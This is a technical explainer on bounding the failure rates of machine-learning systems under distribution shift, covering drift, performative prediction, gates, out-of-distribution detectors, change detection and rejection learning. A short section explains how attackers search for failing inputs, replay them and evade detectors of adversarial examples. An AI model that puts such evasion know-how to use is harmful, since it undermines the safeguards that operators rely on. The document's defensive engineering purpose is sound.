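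Limits on the density ratio multiply over successive periods instead of adding. If no condition class can grow by more than a tenth of its current share in a month, its share after a year is at most 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times the original. Under within-class invariance, the error rate of 0.1% then stays below 0.32%, a much tighter bound than 6.1%. But this limit rules out new classes, because a class whose share starts at zero can never grow under it.

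### How much old data to use

Drift also affects retraining. Recent data are few and give imprecise estimates, while older data describe a distribution that has since changed. Let Δ be the drift from one input to the next, r the number of recent inputs that the developers use, and ν the VC dimension of the family of models. Leaving out constant factors, the gap between a model's error rate on these inputs and its error rate today is at most about

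√(ν/r) + r · Δ

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the drift. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best window and the error that remains:

r = (ν / (4Δ²))^(1/3), error = 1.89 · (ν · Δ)^(1/3)

Suppose 1,000 labelled inputs arrive each month, D is 0.5%, and ν is 10. Then Δ is 0.0005%, and the best window is about 4,640 inputs.

| Window | Sampling error | Drift | Total |
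|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 4.6 months | 4.6% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 12 months | 2.9% | 6.0% | 8.9% |

Because of the cube root, halving the total takes drift that is eight times slower, or eight times as many inputs per month.

In 1991, David Helmbold and Philip Long studied how to track a slowly changing rule. A year later, Peter Bartlett introduced the assumption that the change from each distribution to the next has a known limit. Mazzetto and Upfal recount that later work showed an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3) is achievable under this assumption, and that no method can guarantee a smaller error, apart from constant factors.

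These methods require knowing Δ in advance, which Mazzetto and Upfal call unrealistic. Their algorithm chooses the window from the data. It compares the latest r inputs with the latest 2r and looks for a model in the family whose error rates on the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. It keeps doubling r until it finds such a model, then uses the shorter of the two windows.

They prove that the result is as good as the best choice would be if the drift were known, up to a constant factor. Their proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, so in the example above, the 4.6% sampling error alone contributes 97%. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as data accumulate and drift slows, but it would not give this developer a usable number.

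It also applies only to the distribution that produced the latest input, so a developer who has tracked the drift perfectly until today still needs a value of D for next month.

### Where a drift rate could come from

Sampling noise easily hides slow drift when developers measure how much the class shares changed in past months. With 100 classes and 1,000 inputs a month, the formula used earlier for class shares limits the average error in the estimated shares only to 16 percentage points in total variation. Reducing this limit to 0.5 points takes a million inputs every month. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) presents a method that chooses a window for estimating such shares and uses the data to judge the sampling error. This gives better estimates of the current shares, but again doesn't limit how fast they may change next.

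Comparing months a year apart makes slow drift easier to detect, but it gives only an average rate. A 6% shift in the distribution over a year could have happened almost entirely in one month.

The task sometimes provides a better limit. Suppose an airline has 200 aircraft that each produce the same share of the images, and its workshop can replace the camera on only one aircraft per month. New cameras can then change at most another 0.5% of the images each month, however different the new images look. After a year, the limit is 12 aircraft out of 200, or 6%. The engineer can check the fleet's size and the workshop's capacity without collecting any images.

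Such a limit covers only one cause of drift. A software update that alters the images could reach all 200 aircraft overnight, so the engineer needs a separate rule against installing such an update without a new test. Other causes, such as changes in weather or flight schedules, need their own limits, and these limits add together to bound the total drift.

### Sudden changes of regime

A drift rate poorly describes an environment that stays almost the same for years and then changes within a day. A rate of 0.5% a month could be correct for 95 months and far too low in the next. Financial markets behave somewhat like this, as does a hospital at the start of an epidemic.

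Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies an environment that switches at random between a calm regime and a crisis. Let crises make up a share π of the training data and π′ of the inputs in use, and let the model's error rates be R₀ in calm periods and R₁ in crises. Then

change in error rate = (π′ − π) · (R₁ − R₀)

This is the weighted sum over condition classes again, with two classes. If crises grow from 10% to 40% of inputs, and the error rate is 12% on crises and 2% on other inputs, the overall error rate rises from 3% to 6%.

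Poudel tested whether a developer could have predicted the rise, using daily prices of ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would go up or down the next day, then tested them on the following two years. Another statistical model sorted the days into two regimes, calm and crisis. For each of the 84 test periods, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crisis days by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the regimes apart.

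The rank correlation between the penalty and the change in error rate was 0.73 when the penalty used the actual share of crisis days in the test period, but 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero, when it used training data alone. A classifier could separate crisis days from other days with over 96% accuracy, so the difficulty was not in recognising a crisis.

Part of the 0.73 correlation arises by construction, because the change in the share of crisis days enters both the penalty and the change in error rate. The forecast that scored 0.08 was weak because it used the probability that a crisis follows a calm day in place of the share of crisis days over two years. Suppose this probability is 1% and a crisis has a 3% chance of ending each day. In the long run, 25% of days are crisis days, so the forecast compares 1% with 25% and predicts a large shift even if nothing changes.

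Even if the developer knew both of these probabilities exactly, the share of crisis days over two years would vary around 25% with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. In practice, the developer would have to estimate them from about 15 crises in eight years of data. The preprint's main conclusion, that nobody can yet estimate the penalty reliably before deployment, therefore seems right for rare regimes, although this test is not strong evidence for it. Poudel presents the method as a way to diagnose failures after they happen.

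An engineer does not need to predict when a crisis will occur if they test the model separately in each regime and use the higher error rate. In the example this gives 12%, which holds even if the crisis never ends. If 12% is too high, the operator can switch the system off during a crisis, as Waymo does before a storm. Neither measure helps with a kind of crisis that is absent from the data.

### How a controller's errors build up

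A system that acts on the world affects its own later inputs. Suppose a model learns to steer a small vehicle by imitating a human driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the training data contain few views from the edge. One steering error can take the vehicle to the edge, where the model is more likely to make another.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound on this effect. Let e be the probability, at each step, that the model chooses a different action from the driver in the states that the driver's actions produce. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean the vehicle is off the road.

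1. Imagine that the driver and the model start in the same state, with the same traffic and weather. They pass through identical states until the model first acts differently.
2. The probability that this first difference occurs at any particular step is at most e, because the model is still in a state that the driver would have reached.
3. The probability that the model has acted differently at some point within t steps is therefore at most te. So the distribution of states at step t differs from the driver's by at most te in total variation.
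4. The extra cost at step t is also at most te. Over T steps, the total is at most

e · (1 + 2 + … + T) = e · T · (T + 1) / 2

With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, the final distribution of states may differ from the driver's by up to 10%, and the total extra cost is at most 5.05. If each mistake affected only a single step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. Some tasks come close to the 5.05 limit. For example, if mistakes are independent and a vehicle that leaves the road stays off it, the expected extra cost is 4.9.

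The task determines the horizon T. For example, a parking manoeuvre that takes 10 seconds, with ten decisions a second, has 100 steps, which an engineer can work out from a description of the manoeuvre. Developers have to measure e in tests, but the tests need only states from human driving, which they can collect before the model controls a vehicle. Unlike most bounds on distribution shift, this one therefore needs no data from deployment and no guess about the size of the shift.

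However, the bound quickly becomes useless as tasks get longer. At e = 0.001, te reaches 100% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second.

Engineers can shorten the horizon by changing the task. If a person puts the vehicle back in its proper position after every 25 steps, the 100 steps become four tasks of 25, and the limit on the extra cost falls from 5.05 to 1.3. The limit would also fall, to about 5 · 0.001 · 100 = 0.5, if the vehicle always returned to the driver's path within 5 steps of a mistake. But the model has to recover from states that are rare in its training data, so engineers need separate evidence that it can.

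### Keeping a controller near its data

A controller could also avoid unfamiliar states. A simple method is to estimate how common each combination of state and action is in the training data and forbid the rare ones, but a familiar action can still lead to a state from which every further action is unfamiliar. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone flying straight towards a tree. The next metre is clear until the drone reaches the tree, and by then it is too late to turn.

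Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this by looking at the whole future path. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system stays near a chosen state. For a state s₀ and an action a₀, a Lyapunov density model gives

G(s₀, a₀) = smallest value, over all later actions, of the largest −log P(s_t, a_t) on the path

P is the density of the training data, so a large −log P means a combination is unfamiliar. G is the value of −log P at the least familiar point the controller will have to pass through, even if it makes the best possible choices from then on. The controller may take an action only if G is at most −log c, where c is the lowest density the engineer accepts.

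For example, suppose two actions both have a density of 0.3 and c is 0.1. After the first, even the best path passes through a density of 0.001. After the second, the controller can keep the density at 0.15 or above forever. The simple method permits both actions, while the Lyapunov density model permits only the second.

To calculate G, an algorithm starts with −log P for every combination. It then repeatedly raises any value that is lower than the best value available at the next step. Each repetition takes one more future step into account.

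Kang and colleagues prove that a controller which starts inside the permitted set can always stay there. The proof assumes that the next state follows exactly from the current state and action, so it does not allow for a gust of wind or another driver's decision. It also assumes the true G, but developers usually have to learn an approximation from data. Kang and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee holds if the errors in the approximation are limited.

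How people collected the data matters too. In one of the paper's examples, a simple system spirals away from its centre unless the controller corrects it. When the data came from random actions that were mostly close to zero, the system could safely stay in only a small part of the region with the densest data, compared with most of that region when the data came from a controller that already stabilised the system.

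The engineer also has to choose the threshold c. In one experiment, a simulated hopping robot fell over when the threshold was too low and stood still when it was too high. Even a good threshold gives only a support bound. The controller stays where training data exist, but it may spend most of its time in a small part of that region where the model does badly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that familiar inputs do not guarantee accurate outputs.

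### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can also cause a shift without controlling anything, if people act on its predictions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this with a distribution Q(θ) that depends on the deployed model's parameters θ. They call the distribution sensitive to degree s if, for any two models,

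W(Q(θ), Q(θ′)) ≤ s · |θ − θ′|

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and |θ − θ′| is the distance between the two sets of parameters. Small changes to the model can then cause only small shifts.

Developers commonly respond to a shift by retraining on the new data, but the new model causes another shift. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single model if

s < γ / β

The number γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Each round multiplies the distance to the final model by at most sβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, five rounds remove at least 96% of the distance.

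In a version of their coin example, the chance of heads is 70% before anyone makes a forecast, and it rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%. A retrained model then forecasts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the chance both converge to 75%.

If the reaction is stronger, retraining may never settle. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam there and use it when the app doesn't. Every prediction will then be wrong, and the retrained model will alternate between the two predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail in this way if any one of their conditions does not hold. One of these conditions concerns the shape of the loss, and neural networks generally don't meet it.

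Later work relaxes the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the requirement on the shape of the loss but makes a stronger assumption about sensitivity. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, train on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one, and their method converges for a broader class of problems.

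Retraining can settle on a model that does not have the lowest loss. In the coin example, a forecast of 83% gives the lowest squared error, even though it raises the chance of heads to only 77%, because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this effect steering, in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. When the error rate falls after a new release, the developer should therefore check whether the model got better at predicting or made the population easier to predict.

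For a bound before release, the more useful result is one that the survey gives for replacing a model θ with a new model θ′:

loss of θ′ in use ≤ loss of θ′ on data collected under θ + L · s · |θ′ − θ|

L is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data, as in the earlier Wasserstein inequality. If L is 1, s is 0.2 and the parameters move by 0.1, the allowance is 0.02. The developer can calculate everything except L and s from existing data. But the formula covers a change from one model to another, so it gives no allowance for the first release, when people go from having no predictions to having some.

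### Measuring how strongly people react

Estimating s from ordinary records is difficult. If a bank's model always gives the same score to the same kind of applicant, the bank cannot use the records to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the applicant's circumstances. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the bank can separate them if it adds suitable randomness to its scores, and in some cases if the scores take only a few distinct values. In both cases, it has to record the scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers used this approach to look for effects of predictions on outcomes in Wisconsin's early warning system for high-school dropout. If the warnings helped, predicting that a student would drop out should have made dropping out less likely.

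Direct experiments give clearer evidence. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranges search results to measure how far a search engine can redirect web traffic. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an existing study of search advertisements for a similar purpose. In that study, moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase on the second position's click rate of 2.3%.

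The second of these works defines performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of a firm's possible actions could cause. Measuring the effect of one action, as in the advertisement result, therefore gives a lower limit. A guarantee requires an upper limit on the effect of every change the developers might make.

A system's reach puts a rough upper limit on the change it can cause. If 10% of drivers use a navigation app, at most 10% can change their route because they saw its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly note that a traffic service with fewer users has less effect on traffic. The 10% limits only the direct effect, since other drivers may change route to avoid a jam that the app's users cause. The limit also rises as the app gains users.

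### People who look for failures

Some people change their inputs deliberately to get a better result. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, applicants could change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Applicants incurred a penalty that grew with the square of the change, and they shifted each changeable feature in proportion to its weight in the model. Doubling the penalty for a given change halved the shift.

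This suggests a way to bound the shift without any record of past behaviour. Suppose approval is worth at most £500 to an applicant and each additional credit line costs £100 in fees and effort. An applicant who weighs costs against benefits will open at most five. The engineer can then test the model on applications with up to five additional credit lines.

The argument depends on people being rational and well informed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that standard models of this kind predict abrupt changes in behaviour that often do not match reality. The argument also fails for a person who wants the system to make a mistake for its own sake, or who works for someone with a larger budget, because the value of an approval does not limit what they will spend.

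Past frequencies also don't predict how often an attacker will send a given type of input. If none of 10,000 logged inputs was an attack, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of attacks is 0.03%, but this limit holds only while inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the log. An attacker can study the system, find an input that makes it fail, and send that input as often as the system allows, so a type of input with a probability of one in a billion under P can become the most common one within hours.

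The bound has to rest on what the attacker can access and change. For each ordinary input x, let A(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker could turn it into, including x itself. The worst-case error rate is the share of inputs x for which the model gets at least one member of A(x) wrong. A model may get 1% of ordinary inputs wrong and still have a worst-case error rate of 30%, if for another 29% some permitted change leads to a mistake. If attackers control at most a share a of the inputs, and those inputs are otherwise typical, the overall error rate is at most

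(1 − a) · 1% + a · 30%

If attackers can also choose which inputs to start from, the engineer should replace the 30% with 100%.

The task analysis therefore has to establish who can submit inputs, which parts of an input they can alter, and how many they can send. If one person can open at most 20 accounts, each limited to 10 inputs a day, then a is at most 0.2% in a system that handles 100,000 inputs a day. For systems where a single successful attack may cause serious harm, the relevant number is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

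A limit on attempts also works only if attackers cannot practise outside the deployed system. Someone who obtains a copy of the model can search for a failure in private and then needs only one attempt on the deployed system.

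## Checking and enforcing the bound in use

An engineer can make a bound on distribution shift true by having the system refuse every input outside it. If the airport sign detector switches itself off above 30 knots, it never has to classify an image from a faster aircraft. The bound then covers only the inputs that the system accepts, and a fallback, usually a person or a safe stop, has to handle the rest:

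overall failure rate = Pr(accepted and wrong) + Pr(refused) · f

Here f is the fallback's failure rate. In the earlier example, the overall error rate was 0.53%. Rainy nights made up 5% of use and the detector got 4% of those inputs wrong, so refusing them all removes 0.2 percentage points from the overall rate. If the crew fail on 1% of the refused inputs, the overall rate falls to 0.38%. If they fail on 6%, it rises to 0.63%, and leaving the detector on would have been safer.

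### Gates and fallbacks

A gate on measured conditions is the easiest kind of refusal to justify, because the engineer knows exactly what it excludes. It needs a sensor and a margin for the sensor's errors. If a rain gauge can read up to 10% too low, the gate has to close at a reading of 45 millimetres per hour to keep the true rainfall at or below 50. If the gauge reports only every ten minutes, the gate needs a further margin for how much the rain can intensify between reports.

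A gate can also enforce a frequency bound. For example, software can count rainy-night operations and switch the detector off on rainy nights whenever one more would take their share of the past year's operations above 5%. The 5% bound then no longer depends on a forecast, though the detector will be off more often in a wet year.

The fallback needs enough time to act. A detector that refuses an individual image has only the 1.2 seconds calculated earlier to do so before the warning comes too late. But if a gate closes before the aircraft leaves its parking position, the crew know from the start that they must look for signs themselves.

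Refusals also tend to happen at the same time, as when Waymo's cars sent remote staff more requests than they could answer during the San Francisco blackout. The engineer therefore has to size the fallback for the period with the most refusals. An aircraft can stop safely while taxiing but not in flight, so the fallback cannot always be to stop.

### Detectors on the raw input

Some conditions, such as glare off wet concrete, have no dedicated sensor. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch them by scoring how much each input differs from the training data and rejecting inputs that score too high.

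Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review these detectors from a safety engineer's point of view. They want developers to state the requirement as a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

Numbers also make the cost visible. Suppose unlisted conditions make up 0.77% of inputs, as in the earlier pilot, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly refusing 5% of ordinary inputs. The earlier guarantee of 1.27% improves to

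5 × 0.1% + 10% × 0.77% ≈ 0.58%

However, the system now refuses 5.7% of all inputs, and only about one refusal in eight concerns an unlisted condition.

The 90% is also hard to justify. Developers measure it on unusual inputs they have collected, but r covers conditions that nobody thought of. Hodge and colleagues note that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unusual samples the evaluators choose. They cite a comparison of five scoring methods in which none was best across all data sets and models.

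Detectors do worst on unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues describe a "feature gap", in which two objects differ in meaning but share the texture or shape that the detector relies on. They list detecting such inputs as an open problem. One method they cite identifies them with over 90% accuracy, but someone must first give it the names of the unfamiliar classes, and that list may again be incomplete.

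An input's familiarity doesn't establish whether it is safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They distinguish inputs outside the operating conditions from inputs within those conditions that the model never learned properly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is an example of the first kind, and a rare European sign can be an example of the second. A gate on location would exclude the Chinese sign but not the rare European one.

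Some failures can't be detected by checking inputs one at a time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an attacker who finds one ordinary-looking input that the model gets wrong can send it repeatedly, so that only the cluster of copies looks suspicious. They also cite a study of ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples, in which attacks bypassed all ten.

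### A risk limit that failed outside its calibrated range

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tests a refusal rule on a simulated robot arm. One model proposes a movement from camera images and a written instruction, and the software adds random noise to it to create several candidates. A second model predicts whether the best candidate would be unsafe, which here mostly means pressing too hard on an object. The robot moves only if the predicted risk is below a threshold. Singh and colleagues set the threshold on held-out data, aiming for at most 5% of executed movements to be unsafe. Without refusals, 8.6% were unsafe.

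They repeated the test on many random divisions of the data. The table gives the median results and how often the 5% limit held.

| Change after calibration | Unsafe share of executed movements | Share of movements executed | Divisions in which the limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 78% | 86% |
| More randomness in the model | 4.1% | 71% | 81% |
| Different objects | 3.8% | 69% | 78% |
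| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 72% | 79% |
| Noise of 0.25, after calibration up to 0.20 | 8.7% | 84% | 34% |

The median stayed below 5% under three shifts. (The preprint's text says four, but its results show only these three.) The median exceeded 5% once the noise left the calibrated range, reaching 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21 and 11.2% at 0.30.

At a noise level of 0.25, the robot also refused less often than before. An operator watching only the refusal rate would have concluded that conditions had improved. Because the developers choose the noise level, a simple gate at 0.20 would have prevented this failure.

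Singh and colleagues also tried using the disagreement between candidate movements as a warning sign, because it required no extra computation. The disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise level but almost none with unsafe movements. It could therefore have helped detect when the noise had left its range, but not choose which movements to refuse.

The limit is weaker than the preprint claims. Its theorem states that at most 5% of executed movements are unsafe, but the calibration rule counts unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, including refusals. If the robot executes 78% of movements, the rule allows up to 6.4% of those executed (5% / 78%) to be unsafe. All the results come from simulation.

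### How long a shift takes to notice

A statistical test on recent inputs can detect that a class has become more common even if every input looks normal. Suppose "night and rain" made up 1% of the test inputs, and the engineer wants to know if it rises to 5%. Software keeps a running score:

- For each input from the class, the score rises by ln(5%/1%) = 1.61.
- For any other input, it falls by ln(99%/95%) = 0.041.
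- The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(1,000) = 6.9.

If the share stays at 1%, the probability that the score ever reaches 6.9 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the share rises to 5%, the score gains 5% · 1.61 − 95% · 0.041 ≈ 0.041 per input on average. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and the average delay is roughly

ln(1,000) / 0.041 ≈ 170 inputs

The true average delay is slightly higher because the score usually jumps past the threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm probability can have an average delay below this ratio.

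| Change in the class's share | Average gain per input | Inputs before the alarm | Time at 20 inputs a day | Inputs from the class meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 0.041 | 170 | 8 days | 8 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 1,800 | 3 months | 35 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 19,000 | 2.6 years | 2 |

If the system fails on every input from the class, the last column also gives the number of failures before the alarm. Eight missed signs may be tolerable when a pilot is also looking. But if the rare class leads to collisions, about two will happen before the alarm. For such classes, the engineer needs either a gate that acts on the first input or evidence before release that the system handles those inputs.

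The calculation starts at the moment of the shift, which nobody knows in advance. In practice, the software resets the score to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that a long quiet period doesn't delay the alarm. False alarms then recur, on average at least 1,000 inputs apart. Raising this minimum average to a million inputs doubles the detection delay to about 330 inputs.

The calculation also assumes independent inputs. If ten operations share one rainy night, the score rises by 16 and the alarm sounds on the first rainy night, even if nothing has changed. Counting nights instead of operations fixes this, but the delay is then 170 nights.

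Finally, the test must be set for a specific alternative. If it is set to detect a rise to 5% but the share rises only to 2%, the score falls on average, and the alarm may take a very long time to sound. Setting it for 2% from the start gives the delay of 1,800 inputs shown in the table. Monitoring more classes adds less delay. For 50 classes with the same overall false-alarm probability, the threshold rises to ln(50,000), and the delay in detecting a rise from 1% to 5% grows from 170 to 260 inputs.

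After an alarm, the engineer wants to know how much the error rate has changed. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) describes a way to estimate this without labelling new inputs. The method records how often selected neurons take values in each of several ranges on the new inputs. It then removes the fewest test examples needed for the remaining test set to show nearly the same frequencies, and recalculates the error rate on that set.

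Suppose the test set in the first example had 900 daytime and 100 night-time images. For the customer who takes half their pictures at night, removing 800 daytime images raises the estimate from 3.8% to the correct 11%, but makes it less precise because only 200 images remain. Removing images also cannot add conditions missing from the test set, and matching neurons one at a time may miss changes in how their values combine. Cheng and colleagues tried the method only in an early feasibility study with handwritten digits.

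None of these tests can detect a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Someone has to check a sample of the system's answers to detect one. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% again takes about 170 checked answers, so if staff check one answer in a hundred, the system processes about 17,000 inputs before they detect the rise.

### Learning with rejection

The ability to refuse also makes guarantees possible that need no prior bound on the shift. Goldwasser and colleagues give the learner labelled examples from P, unlabelled inputs from Q, and a family of classifiers that contains the true rule. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

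1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the family that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the inputs that are left, until no such classifier exists.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples. If h still got more than a fraction ε of the new inputs wrong without refusing them, step 2 could have chosen the true rule, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

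If the family contains classifiers for both possible meanings of the red panels in the earlier example, Rejectron refuses to classify them. The impossibility argument no longer applies because a refusal does not count as an error.

With n labelled examples and n unlabelled inputs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm refuses at most ε* of the inputs from P, and accepts but misclassifies at most 2ε* of the inputs from Q, where

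ε* = √(8ν · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and ν is the family's VC dimension. If ν is 10 and δ is 5%, reaching an ε* of 5% takes about 440,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled inputs from the deployment. The VC dimension of a large neural network is far higher than 10. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the number of examples must grow in proportion to ν/ε², whereas ordinary learning without shift needs only about ν/ε.

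The unlabelled inputs are necessary. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving this. The developers could collect the inputs by running the system at the new site without letting anyone act on its answers. The guarantee also requires the right answer for each input to stay the same, so it does not cover conditional shift.

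The theorem limits refusals only on inputs from P. For the deployed system, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

refusals under Q ≤ refusals under P + TV(P, Q)

If the density ratio never exceeds M, the refusal rate under Q is at most M times the rate under P. So a bound from task analysis is still useful for limiting how many inputs the fallback has to handle. If M is 5 and the system refuses 1% of inputs from P, the fallback has to handle at most 5% of inputs from Q. The refusals may fall mostly on one group of people, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where this would cause harm.

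### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

Instead of deciding about each input, a learner can decide whether to operate at a new site at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives the same kinds of data as Rejectron but either accepts the deployment distribution or rejects all of it. With high probability, two things must hold:

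- If the learner accepts, its classifier's error rate under Q is at most ε.
- If P and Q are equal, it accepts.

The learner may therefore reject a deployment because of a trivial change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes this problem in the early algorithms and develops versions that tolerate some shift.

One of Klivans and colleagues' methods compares the averages of products of input features, such as brightness times contrast, between the training data and the data in use. It rejects if any average differs too much and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, polynomials that nearly agree on the training data also nearly agree in use. With 100 features and products of up to four of them, the method has to compare about 4.6 million averages.

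The method makes no assumptions about Q, but it needs assumptions about P, for instance that the features follow a normal distribution. Even then, for some families of classifiers, the method takes time exponential in the number of features. If no classifier in the family is perfect under both distributions, the guarantee also gets worse in proportion to λ, the smallest combined error rate from the earlier domain-adaptation bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that this dependence on λ is unavoidable.

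*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends these guarantees to neural networks, with a fully polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer when the training distribution meets certain conditions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without assumptions about P, refusing single inputs and rejecting whole deployments are computationally equivalent. Both appear intractable even for classifiers with a single flat boundary, but become tractable for these classifiers if the learner can choose inputs and ask for the right answers to them before it sees the deployment. An engineer does something similar by asking an expert about invented cases during task analysis.

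### Stopping partway through a task

A system that acts over many steps refuses by stopping. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a controller that imitates an expert. The controller has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the states in the new one. Dashcam footage, for example, shows where a driver went but not how they steered.

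Their algorithm picks a small set of alternative controllers that also fit the training recordings, and the main controller stops as soon as any of them would act differently. The proof uses the same rank argument as the allowance from past hospitals. If 19 alternatives and one further controller are drawn at random from the same pool, the further controller has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the first to disagree with the main controller.

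The controller then rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one its costs are close to the expert's until it stops. If the total cost of a run has a fixed limit, longer tasks do not require more recordings. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require recordings in proportion to the square of the task's length, so a task of 100 steps would need 10,000 times as many as a task of one step.

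Goel and colleagues count only the costs incurred before the controller stops. Their example is a car that pulls over safely in a blizzard. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway would satisfy the same guarantee, so the engineer has to assess separately whether the stop is safe.

### A record of assumptions

Every gate, test and fallback relies on assumptions that can become false after release. The record below lists these assumptions for the sign detector, with illustrative values where earlier examples give none. The engineer should choose the thresholds and actions before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. An assumption that nobody can monitor should stay in the record with "none" in the third column.

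The thresholds of 19 and 25 keep the probability of a false alarm below 1 in 1,000 per check, provided the sampled operations are independent.

| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft taxis at 30 knots or less | Operating manual | Speed sensor, accurate to 1 knot | 29 knots | Switch the detector off and tell the crew |
| A sign 85 metres away is at least 24 pixels wide | Geometry, camera data sheet, sign standard | Check of camera model and image resolution at start-up | Any change | Keep the detector off until it passes a new test |
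| At most 5% of operations take place on rainy nights | Weather records, flight schedule | Count over the past 12 months | 5% | Switch off on rainy nights |
| Unlisted conditions make up at most 0.77% of operations | Second half of the pilot | Reviewers classify 1,000 random operations a month | 19 unlisted | Exclude the new conditions until testers have covered them |
| At most 6% of rainy-night images are wrong | Tests at four airports | Staff label one image from each of 200 rainy-night operations | 25 errors | Switch off on rainy nights and investigate |
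| New cameras change at most 0.5% of images a month | Workshop capacity, fleet of 200 | Maintenance log | A second aircraft in one month | Test images from the new cameras before further use |
| "No Entry" signs keep their meaning and design | Airport sign standard | Notices of amendments to the standard | Any relevant amendment | Review the labels and repeat the tests |
| Crews find the signs when the detector is off | Simulator trials | Reports of missed signs | One report | Require a ground vehicle to lead the aircraft when the detector is off |

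## Open-ended tasks: general-purpose models and agents

The airport sign detector has one job, so its engineers can list the conditions it will meet. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives whatever people type, and the users decide what the task is. How much of the method still works depends on who controls the task:

- A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a general model still decides the assistant's purpose and powers.
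- The company behind an open chat assistant cannot decide what people will ask, but it can count what they have asked so far.
- An agent uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor over many steps, so many of its inputs follow from its own earlier actions.

### A general model in a narrow product

Suppose a bank's assistant helps customers who have lost a card. Customers can type anything, so a support bound on their messages excludes almost nothing. But the bank can limit what the assistant does. If the surrounding software lets it block cards and order new ones but gives it no way to move money, no message can make it empty an account. This limit holds under any distribution of inputs, provided that it is enforced by the software and not just by an instruction to the model.

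Logs of the bank's earlier phone and chat service can support a frequency bound. Without logs, developers can test on simulated conversations, but these may differ a lot from real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares the two for customer-service agents:

| Words the customer writes in a conversation | Simulated | Production |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 | 22.4% | 89.0% |
| 51 to 199 | 62.7% | 10.9% |
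| 200 or more | 14.9% | 0.1% |

The total variation between the two columns is 67 percentage points. If an assistant fails in 10% of the short conversations and 4% of all others, its failure rate is 5.3% in simulation and 9.3% in production. The developers could correct for length by weighting the classes, but other differences are harder to count. Human annotators correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations and 42 of 50 real ones.

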